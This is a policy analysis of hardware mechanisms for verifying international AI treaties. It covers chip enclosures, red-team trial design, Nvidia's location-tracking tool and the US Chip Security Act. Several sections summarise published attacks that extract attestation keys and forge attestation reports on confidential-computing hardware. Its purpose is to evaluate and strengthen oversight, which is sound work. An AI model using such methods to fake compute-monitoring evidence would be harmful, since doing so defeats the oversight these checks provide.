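| A server or rack | Engineers can use standard sizes and fit it to existing chips, but need a way to carry heat out | Could stop up to 72 chips | Include spares, or open it under supervision |
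| A room | Works with any chip, but needs permanent cameras and regular inspections | Costs an investigation | Technicians make ordinary repairs under observation |

A barrier around the chip is the hardest to get through, because an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam. It would also take the longest to put in place. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG hardware into all leading designs would take one to four years, and that unmodified chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, that is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker begins work. Server and rack enclosures avoid much of this delay, but an attacker who opens one reaches every chip inside.

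Secure rooms are the most familiar technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes rooms with radio shielding, double-door entrances that stop people from following each other in, and shielded racks for the systems that hold the most sensitive models. It also calls for AI chips that protect those models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. These rooms are meant to stop thieves, and the owner employs the guards. Under a treaty, the owner is the party that might cheat, so inspectors could reuse the doors and shielding but would need their own cameras and seals.

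Prices are hard to compare because nobody has published the cost of a finished enclosure. If owners accepted an increase of 1–2% on a $30,000 chip, an enclosure could cost $300–600 per chip, including installation. At that rate, an enclosure for a rack of 72 chips could cost roughly $22,000–43,000. The rack enclosure looks easier to afford because the chips share its sensors and batteries, provided that repairs don't use up the savings.

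False alarms could easily cost more than the enclosures. If 100,000 chips each had their own enclosure and 1% of the enclosures reacted by mistake each year, there would be about three false alarms a day. If the enclosures destroyed the chips when they reacted, this would cost $30 million a year. If they only erased keys, inspectors could check the chips and install new keys. With enclosures around whole racks, the same 1% rate would affect as many chips on average, but the rate would probably be higher because a rack's enclosure has more surface and sensors.

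Frequent alarms also make cheating easier. A state that had opened 50 chips could report them among 1,000 innocent failures, and inspectors would have to examine nearly all of them to be confident of finding all 50 opened chips. This favours starting with a simple tamper-evident design that has few ways to fail.

For a treaty needed within a few years, sealed servers in a monitored room are probably the most practical combination. A technician could open a server in front of a camera, replace the failed part and apply a new seal, and inspectors could later examine a random sample of the repairs. Chip-level shields could replace some of this supervision as new hardware arrived.

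### From a cooled prototype to volume production

The first milestone is a sealed server with current AI chips that runs at full load for three months. An independent laboratory should run an identical unsealed server beside it and publish the temperatures, speeds and failures of both. A reasonable standard is a performance loss of no more than 2%, with every tamper sensor on throughout. Success would show that cooling is manageable, but it would be little evidence of security. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to three years runs to April 2028 at the latest, so the lack of such a result by the end of 2028 would be a clear sign that the work was behind schedule.

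Next, someone has to measure the false-alarm rate during ordinary operation, including shipping, storage, power cuts and repairs. A rate below 0.1% a year would mean fewer than 100 false alarms a year among 100,000 enclosures. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 enclosure-years, for example from 3,000 units over one year, which is more than a handful of prototypes can provide.

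A published standard should follow. Petrie and colleagues found in 2025 that no existing standard for tamper protection suited AI chips, and the 2024 report suggested modifying FIPS 140-3. A version for treaties should specify the attacker's tools, the time allowed and the number of practice units, and it should cover heat and repairs. It should also require laboratories to report how much work it takes to defeat each additional enclosure. Publication alone would be weak evidence, because a committee can write a standard before any product meets it. Two competing products that passed would be much stronger evidence.

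Volume production is the last milestone. A factory that made 100,000 eight-chip enclosures a year would need five years to protect four million chips. Inspectors should take random units from the production line and repeat the heat and false-alarm tests, since a carefully assembled prototype may perform better than mass-produced enclosures. Ideally, governments would require the year-long attack trial before ordering in bulk, because a flaw is much cheaper to fix in a thousand units than in a million.

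## Judging attacks and red-team trials

In a red-team trial, skilled people try to break a device before a real adversary does. The year-long attack trials suggested above for keys and enclosures are examples. University researchers also attack commercial products on their own initiative, and so far their results make up most of the public evidence on how well attestation resists attack. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, because a device that nobody breaks may be strong, or the attackers may have been too few or too inexperienced, or had too little time or too few units to test.

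### What a trial has to state

The organisers should state the attackers' budget, skill, time and physical access, how many units they received, how much they knew about the design, and whether they were free to publish. Changing any one of these can reverse the result.

A red-team trial's budget has to cover labour as well as equipment. An attack that needs $1,000 of equipment may have taken experts many months to develop, in which case a trial with a total budget of $1,000 would not have found it. Estimates of equipment costs can also be badly wrong. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes a set-up that cost under $1,000, although earlier work had priced that kind of set-up at about $170,000. A trial that ruled out such attacks as too expensive would have produced a worthless result.

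Physical access matters most in a red-team trial, because under a treaty the attacker owns the chips. A trial that only lets attackers send commands over a network tests a different threat.

The number of units matters because physical attackers often ruin chips while they practise. If a method works once in ten tries and destroys the chip the other nine times, a team with three chips has a 27% chance of demonstrating it, while a team with 30 has a 96% chance. Losing that many chips would make little difference to a state that has a million.

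The attackers should also have the full design, since a state that agreed to install the device would have it. Without the design, they spend much of their time working out how the device works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the trusted execution environment on Nvidia's GPUs, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and the researchers had to piece together how it works. A lack of published attacks on such a system is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open one.

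Finally, if the manufacturer can block publication, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of reported successful attacks means the chip is secure. If ten teams attacked a chip and three succeeded, the public might hear only about the seven failures. Organisers can prevent this by naming every team in advance and publishing each outcome, even if they withhold the details until the flaw is fixed.

### Attacks on commercial attestation

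Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments as "confidential computing". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that these separate the company running the chip from the company securing it and from the customer who controls the data. The customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software, but the chipmakers still expect the cloud company to keep attackers away from the hardware, and under a treaty the party running the chip is the suspected attacker.

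In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this gap. Each requires someone to fit a small device inside the server, between the processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices for the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exposed data protected by Intel's SGX, including the keys used to sign attestations. Intel replied that the attack was outside the protection it had described in 2021, and that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It also advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. That advice is sensible for a bank choosing a cloud company, but a treaty verifier would be relying on the other state for information about the machine's physical protection.

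Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked against both Intel and AMD processors. According to KU Leuven, the device it uses cost less than €50, and maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving any trace. That is especially bad for a treaty that relies on inspectors finding evidence of tampering, because they would need a seal or camera to show that someone had opened the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm responded that physical attacks were outside their products' threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel does say that a feature in its newer server processors offers additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

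TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and used it to sign false reports. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on AMD's latest server processors. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work covers three recent lines of its server processors, and repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations.

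The researchers ran AI workloads with no protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check, partly by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, Nvidia's system relies on the Intel or AMD processor in the same server as its trust anchor, so the attack bypassed the GPU without extracting its key. Nvidia states that software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key in its Blackwell GPUs. The attack does not disprove that claim, but the claim does not cover a laboratory that opens the chip. A treaty inspector would still have accepted a false answer.

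The vendors' replies are fair for products they sell to cloud companies. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, as saying that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for this class of technology. A chip can therefore do everything its maker promised and still be useless as evidence against its owner.

Two attacks published in 2026 needed no physical access. One was StackWarp, which The Hacker News (2026) described in January and which could recover a private key from a protected program on an AMD server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.2 out of 10. The score is low partly because the attacker must already have high-level privileges on the server. A state has those privileges on every server it owns, so the cloud industry's severity ratings are a poor guide for treaty planners.

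The second attack, Fabricked, is more worrying. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, using only software that a cloud company already controls. The attack succeeded every time. AMD had promised protection against this kind of attacker, so it acknowledged the flaw and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

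### Breaking one chip or all of them

A class break is an attack that, once found, works on every unit of a design with little extra effort. If a laboratory needs two days to extract the key from one chip, extracting the keys from 10,000 chips would take it 20,000 days, or about 55 years. But someone who stole the key that the chipmaker uses to certify its chips or sign their firmware could produce false statements for all 10,000 at once.

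The time the slow attack takes and the difficulty of hiding it protect a treaty more than the attack's cost does. If a laboratory day cost $5,000, breaking the 10,000 chips would cost $100 million, a third of their purchase price at $30,000 each. A state could afford that, but it would have more trouble running 55 laboratories for a year without anyone revealing the work or an inspector finding an opened chip.

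TEE.fail is an intermediate case. With one machine's key, the researchers could sign false reports on any processor, because the services they attacked accept a report from any genuine Intel processor. A treaty register would list a separate key for each chip, so someone with a stolen key should be able to impersonate only the chip it came from, and inspectors would notice if one key were used for thousands of chips. Chuang and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a list of specific processors known to be in secure places.

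A register doesn't help much if each chip can be broken quickly, though. If technicians could extract a key in two hours after some practice, ten people working ordinary hours could extract the keys from 10,000 chips in a year. Trials should therefore report the time needed to break the hundredth chip as well as the first.

Chuang and colleagues also report that some services have started verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. For a treaty, this check would be circular if the location came from attestation, because someone with a stolen key could fake that too. Inspectors or cameras at the site would provide evidence of the location that doesn't depend on attestation.

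Designers can make some class breaks harder, but they may create others. Petrie's thousands of security blocks give an attacker with a probe no single point to target, but they would probably share a circuit design, so a logical error in one would appear in every block on every chip. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defences against power measurement and deliberate faults. The chip holds no secret, but the authority that issues its licences holds a signing key. Anyone who stole that key could license every chip, and nobody could change the matching public key because it is wired into the hardware. Unless the designers had included spare keys, the only full remedy would be to replace the chips.

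Supply-chain compromise is a class break planted in advance. An ordinary red-team trial could easily miss it because the red team, unlike the people who planted the flaw, doesn't know where it is. Examining more chips helps if the state altered only some of them, but not much if every chip carries the flaw. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would need to take apart 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost about $9 million. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. A trial can measure how well they do this by having a separate team secretly add flaws to some of the units before the inspection.

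### How little a few failed attacks prove

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%. At that rate, a state that made another ten attempts of the same quality would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Organisers would need 59 failed attempts to bring the limit below 5%. To bring it below 1%, they would need 299 year-long trials, which nobody is going to run.

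Even these figures overstate the device's security, because real attempts aren't independent. The WireTap researchers learned from attacking one generation of servers and moved on to the next. The Battering RAM team had published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in December 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and within ten months the same team had a new attack that got around AMD's fix. So the eleventh attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first ten were. A state can also read all the public research without publishing its own.

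Failed attacks are still useful, and a report on how far each team got is often more informative than the final score. If one team defeated the mesh and the light sensors but ran out of time before reaching the key, the device passed the trial but might well be defeated by a team with more time. Confidence in the device can be higher than the 26% alone would justify if ten teams failed at the first layer for reasons that other engineers can check.

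It is easier to run many trials when testing inspectors. If laboratories attack 59 enclosures and inspectors pick out all 59 from a larger batch, the miss rate for that kind of attack is below 5% with 95% confidence. The laboratories should use several methods, because detecting one kind of attack 59 times is almost no evidence that inspectors would detect another.

### Two readings of a successful attack

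One could read the attacks since 2025 as refuting the whole approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes close to this view on mechanisms inside AI chips, whose flaws it expects would take a major effort to fix. Ansari's account of Intel's SGX also fits this view, since it lists a series of earlier attacks and treats them as a warning.

The other reading is that breaks are normal progress towards a sound design. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions of FlexHEG to be imperfect. They suggest that each device install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip from operating if it hasn't. On this view, a flaw that a university finds in 2026 can be fixed before a state tries to exploit it in 2032.

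People on both sides expected successful attacks, so another one shouldn't change either side's view much. They disagree more about how long the repair takes, whether it needs new silicon, and whether anyone can trust the old units again.

| Attack | Time to repair | New silicon needed? | Can old units be trusted again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Most fixes came out before the attack was public; some were due three months after | No | Probably, once updated |
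| Fabricked | Up to eight months after the researchers told AMD | No | Probably, but not reports signed before the update |
| Battering RAM | No complete fix announced | Probably; some newer Intel processors have added protection | Only if the owner can't reach the hardware |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | No fix planned | Yes, for a real fix | Only if the owner can't reach the hardware |

So far, makers have fixed the flaws behind the software attacks but not those behind the physical ones. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to update the memory encryption hardware in its current processors. This is strong evidence against using today's servers to verify a treaty in a rival's unguarded building. It is much weaker evidence against FlexHEG, which would put the AI chip's memory inside the enclosure, where an attacker couldn't attach a device without getting past the tamper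 sensors. The Nvidia result shows that the enclosure would also have to include the server's ordinary processor, or at least not depend on it.

The repairs to the software flaws are encouraging, but the ETH Zurich team told AMD in August 2025, and the public found out in April 2026. Eight months is a long time for a treaty, because a state could finish a large training run in a few weeks. If a chipmaker in country A received such a warning, its government might also know for months that the evidence it was sending to country B could be forged. A treaty would have to require researchers to notify both states at the same time.

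Whether old units can be trusted again depends on whether a permanent key leaked. When an attack exploits a firmware error without exposing a permanent key, an update can restore trust in later reports. AMD's bulletins list the value a chip should report once it has the fix, so a remote verifier can reject chips that are out of date. If someone may have copied a permanent key, no update can undo that. Inspectors would have to visit and install a new key, if the chip allows that, or retire the chip.

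Repeated failures in the same part would also favour the pessimists. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes an ETH Zurich attack on the set-up of a table that AMD processors use to control access to protected memory, and Fabricked also attacked that set-up. Some flaws are easier to contain. According to Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, researchers at TU Dresden found that several protocols for attested connections let an attacker relay a genuine chip's answer from elsewhere. Anjuna sells confidential computing, so it has a reason to play this down, but its claim that a better protocol would fix the problem seems right, and no chip would need replacing.

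The cost of the cheapest successful attack, tracked over several years, is probably the best single indicator. If each new generation of hardware takes ten times as much money and labour to break as the last, the case for optimism is getting stronger. Equipment costing under $1,000 was enough to break the newest servers of 2025, but their makers weren't trying to stop that kind of attack, so the trend that matters for a treaty has barely begun.

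### Milestones for a trial programme

The cheapest first step is to attack designs on paper. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes this approach so that criticism can improve its design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The design also doesn't rely on signing keys or seals alone, so a single successful attack should do less damage. A reasonable milestone is for outside experts to publish a full list of attacks on at least one complete design, with the designers' answers, by the end of 2027.

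The next step is a funded laboratory trial under published rules. It might give each of five teams a year, 100 chips, the full design and the right to publish after a fixed delay. At least two teams should come from outside the chipmaker's country. Five teams of five people at $300,000 per person would cost $7.5 million. The 500 chips would cost $15 million at $30,000 each, although organisers could save much of that by using older chips for practice. Even if all five teams failed, the results would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, so the teams' detailed reports would be more useful than the number of successful attacks.

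The third milestone is a second trial after repairs. Most designs will probably fail their first trial, and stopping there would not show which of the two readings is right. The same teams should attack the repaired version, because they know it best, alongside new teams who might think of different attacks. Asking national laboratories in both rival states to repeat the work would make sense only after this second trial. Their trials should include some secretly altered units to test for supply-chain compromise.

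As of October 2026, no government or independent body appears to have publicly begun such a programme. Ansari cites a proposed scale for auditing AI developers whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, and reports that its designers consider that level not yet feasible. Longview Philanthropy included red-teaming in its call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms, but the $2–10 million on offer also has to pay for designs, prototypes and enclosures. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a publicly backed, open research programme like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A state could be running secret trials, but the results wouldn't reassure a rival that couldn't see them.

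The timing is already tight. A programme that began in January 2028 with a year-long trial, followed by eight months of repairs and a second year-long trial, would finish around September 2030.

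## Judging adoption by chipmakers and lawmakers

A mechanism is no use to a treaty if hardly any chips have it, even if it survives every attack trial. Adoption is also easier to follow than security, because companies announce new features and legislators publish draft bills. The table lists six steps toward adoption, roughly in order of how hard they would be to reverse.

| Step | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
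|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | A chipmaker shows the feature to selected customers or officials | Nvidia did this in 2025 |
| Optional software | Customers can install the feature, and remove it | Nvidia offers this |
| Condition of sale | Some buyers have to use it | Nvidia has announced this for some foreign customers |
| Legal mandate | A government requires it | A US bill is close to passing |
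| Built into silicon | Protected circuits in the chip do the timing or counting | No AI chip is publicly known to have this |
| Use across makers | Competing chipmakers, including Chinese ones, support the same checks | No sign of this |

The step from software to silicon is the largest. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million and the usual time for a major design change at two to three years. A company that builds a feature into silicon therefore commits to it years ahead, whereas it can remove a software feature in the next update.

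### How Nvidia changed its position

When Nvidia said that it "cannot track products after they are sold", it was talking about second-hand Jetson products, which are not data-centre chips, according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. The remark is therefore not strong evidence about AI servers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported.

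That August, after Chinese regulators questioned the company about its chips, it said the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This was an argument against remote shutdown and secret access, neither of which an openly declared location check needs.

Nvidia's location software, named Fleet Intelligence, became public in December 2025. TRT World reported that Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for some months. The software uses the confidential-computing features of recent chips. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell generation first while it looked into older models. Customers would install the software themselves, mainly to monitor the health of their chips.

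On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and open-source, and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be. The location data is meant to support audits by the US Commerce Department.

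The timing had a lot to do with politics. Huang had resigned for 11 days in November after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. He was due to testify before a Senate committee three days after the announcement. The software had existed for about a year, so the announcement marked a change of policy rather than a technical advance, and the scandal explains that change.

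Nvidia went from reportedly demonstrating the software in private to requiring it in under 12 months, which suggests that political pressure can speed up adoption. But a company that adopts a policy under pressure may enforce it loosely once the pressure eases. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that refuses. Until Nvidia withholds chips from someone, the rule has not been shown to work as a condition of sale.

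### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and dividing one by the other gives

100,000 / 20,200,000 ≈ 0.5%

However, Nvidia counts physical chips of any model, while Epoch AI counts computing power. If every covered chip were an A100, which does about a third as much work as an H100, the share would be closer to 0.16%. If every one were a newer chip with the computing power of 2.5 H100s, it would be about 1.2%. Nvidia hasn't published the mix of models, so the safest estimate is that the tool covers about 1% of the world's AI computing power or less.

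If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, Nvidia will have to more than triple the tool's coverage each year to keep even that share. The tool also covers only about a quarter as many chips as smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025.

The new requirement should raise the number, but nobody outside Nvidia can say by how much. As Nvidia described it, the rule does not apply to American cloud companies, foreign companies that run chips only for themselves, or anything inside the United States. A chip counts as "covered" if the tool monitors it, even if no outside party has confirmed where it is.

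### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD does not appear to have publicly offered anything like Fleet Intelligence for its data-centre GPUs. Its Versal chips, which are built to resist physical attack, are a different kind of product. CSIS found that AMD, Intel and Nvidia had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the original Chip Security Act. AMD therefore hasn't reached the first step for location verification, although a US mandate would apply to its exported AI chips as well as Nvidia's.

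Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If they are right, Google has used tracking at scale since at least May 2025, without any law requiring it. This is good evidence that a large operator finds tracking practical and worth paying for. It is weak evidence of how well tracking would detect cheating under a treaty, when Google would be one of the companies under inspection, because Google currently owns both the chips and the tracking system and has no reason to deceive itself.

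There appears to be no public evidence that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, has taken any step toward adopting hardware-enabled verification. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since a Chinese company might not advertise such work. But this gap matters more than any other for a treaty between the United States and China, because even if Nvidia put a perfect location check on every chip it sold, China could still run a forbidden project on Huawei chips without one.

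### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the most important attempt to turn these voluntary measures into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. As introduced, the bill (Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) required every advanced AI chip to have a location-verification mechanism before it was exported.

Later versions give the Commerce Department much more choice. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill in June, defines a "chip security mechanism" to include any of the following:

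- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is allowed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted landmark server.

Commerce can pick different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. An audit or a signal check may be enough on its own, because any method is acceptable if it gives reliable evidence of whether someone has diverted a chip. The bill calls the company's promise an "attestation", but treaty researchers use that word for a signed message from a chip.

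For export control this flexibility is reasonable. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia probably knows where its chips are, and an inspector can count them without any new technology. For a treaty, the same flexibility means that Congress could pass the bill and every company could comply without using hardware-enabled verification on any more chips. A rival state would also refuse to rely on a statement by the owner.

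Audits have a weakness too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the Act's text supports the point. Commerce could fix this weakness by requiring surprise inspections in its regulations.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or a kill switch. It also does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. A treaty limiting AI training would have to cover American data centres, so the bill leaves out much of the computing power that a rival would most want to check.

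The June 2026 text also drops the May 2025 instruction for Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is doing. This change has had less attention. Commerce may still study any method it thinks appropriate, but Congress has mostly dropped the part of the text closest to usage logging while keeping its interest in where chips are.

### Longer deadlines

The Act's deadlines run from the day it becomes law. Rehman compared the deadlines in the May 2025 version with those in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

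| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Rules on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate, within two more years | Commerce may require them, within two more years |
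| Latest date for stronger mechanisms if the Act became law on 31 December 2026 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |

The June amendment keeps the March deadlines and adds two more, for a first report within 210 days and draft regulations within 270. Counting from the same starting date, the report would be due by late July 2027, the draft regulations by late September, and the basic requirement by the end of that year. Commerce could act before these deadlines.

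Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. That may be right, but the association's well-known public objection came in March 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had published a draft the previous August that already allowed one year for the basic mechanism. Any lobbying behind that change must have come before the draft. The change also had a practical reason, since six months is very little time to write rules for a global industry.

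### Where the bill stands

The House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, people familiar with the private talks told the reporter Maggie Eastland. They also said that the text had changed very little. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill and the final package was not public.

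Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, which is a good reason for confidence. But there is some reason for caution, because negotiators removed a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

Two other bills are moving through Congress with the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict which chipmaking machines China can buy. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

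Together these measures could make treaty verification harder even if they work as their sponsors intend. If China can't buy American chips, more of its computing power will come from Chinese chips, which carry no American security features. The Match Act might slow production of those chips, but it wouldn't make them easier to verify.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and if other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips that lack the required security mechanisms. Strong sales by Huawei could therefore weaken the rules on Nvidia, so a treaty planner should watch for a waiver as closely as for the law itself.

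### Whether the industry can comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

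Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia never put this in writing, and that the company did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster also supports the bill, so he has a reason to say tracking is feasible. His account would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it much easier to believe, because a company is unlikely to require customers to use a tool that it thinks cannot work.

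Location software on recent Nvidia chips no longer looks infeasible, but calling it untested is still partly fair, because nobody has published how often Fleet Intelligence raises false alarms or how often a determined smuggler can fool it. CSIS also points out that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal often has an innocent explanation.

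The trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. The complaint is fair, but less so now that Nvidia's own requirement could serve as the large trial the associations asked for, if someone publishes the results.

Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have operating licences and to verify them before connecting, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. He had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he would propose rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he went on to co-sponsor, contains no such rule, and its later text specifically avoids calling for kill switches.

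A licence check is closer than a location check to what some treaties would need, because the issuer can limit how long a chip runs. It would also be far more contentious, because one government could stop chips worldwide. Given what happened to the idea the first time, a forecast should change very little when a bill is announced, and more if a committee votes in favour.

### What this says about treaties

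The best argument for counting these developments as a sign that treaties are feasible is that a treaty could build on them. Nvidia now has servers that receive location data, software that runs in real data centres, and staff who handle customers' problems. US officials will learn to use the results in audits. Companies have already paid for most of this, and customers pay no licence fee for an extra chip. Building the same system from scratch would probably delay a treaty body by a year or more.

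Commercial incentives also encourage adoption. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval for chips. The June text of the Act asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would give many other sellers the same reason to adopt them.

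The field data could be even more valuable. If one chip in 1,000 failed its location check by mistake, 100,000 covered chips would produce about 100 such failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Nvidia could also report how many chips are offline on an ordinary day, which determines how many inspections a treaty would need to find a missing chip.

The same data would provide very little evidence about cheating. Until now most users have chosen to install the tool, and smugglers presumably did not. If Nvidia reported that none of its 100,000 chips had moved, the most likely explanation would be that it was mostly monitoring honest customers. The new rule improves the sample by including some customers who would not have volunteered, but a smuggler can still buy through a company that is not a neocloud.

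Even a perfect record against smugglers would not show that Fleet Intelligence works against a state with its own laboratories. The software runs on the owner's machine and relies on Nvidia's confidential computing, which researchers have bypassed by opening a server. Nvidia can publish the code to help outsiders look for hidden functions, but that doesn't prove that an owner is running the published version on the declared chip.

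Control of the service is just as one-sided. Nvidia operates it and supports audits by the US government, so China would have no reason to believe the service's reports about American chips.

Adoption of a location system for export control is decent evidence that the system can run at scale, but weak evidence that it could verify a treaty. Most of the information relevant to treaties will come from what Congress, the Commerce Department and the chipmakers do next.

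Commerce's choice of mechanisms is the first thing to watch, and it should be known by the end of 2027 if the Act passes this month. If Commerce relies on audits and company statements, the law will have done almost nothing for verification hardware. If it requires signal checks for most exported chips and publishes the error rates, planners will have data on how reliable the checks are. Commerce could also keep a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the register could help verify a later treaty. That seems right, since a register is cheap to keep and would take years to reconstruct afterwards.

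The assessment due two years after enactment could be more useful than the mandate. Under the June text, Commerce must estimate the cost of tampering with chips or getting around the mechanisms at scale. An official estimate would help show whether a method that defeats one chip would also work on thousands, unless Commerce put it in the classified annex the bill allows.

A new chip design would be stronger evidence than any of this. CSIS estimates that major changes take two to three years, so if Nvidia began work in January 2027 on circuits that timed location checks inside protected hardware, it would finish between January 2029 and January 2030. If no large chipmaker had announced such a design by the end of 2029, that would suggest that export control had not moved beyond software. An announcement from Huawei would be more informative than another one from Nvidia, especially if Huawei's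 chips answered the same challenge as Nvidia's and let a foreign verifier check the reply.

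## Judging whether rival states would accept the mechanism

Nvidia and Huawei will only build chips that answer the same challenge if both governments let them. Under a treaty, each government would check the other's chips and have its own checked. Each would fear that the other had altered its chips to send false reports. Each would also fear that the verification hardware in its own chips was being used to spy on its work, or that a foreign government could use it to switch off its data centres.

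*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the verifier's problem the assurance dilemma. Two rivals may both want a deal, but neither can tell whether the other will keep it. The paper quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

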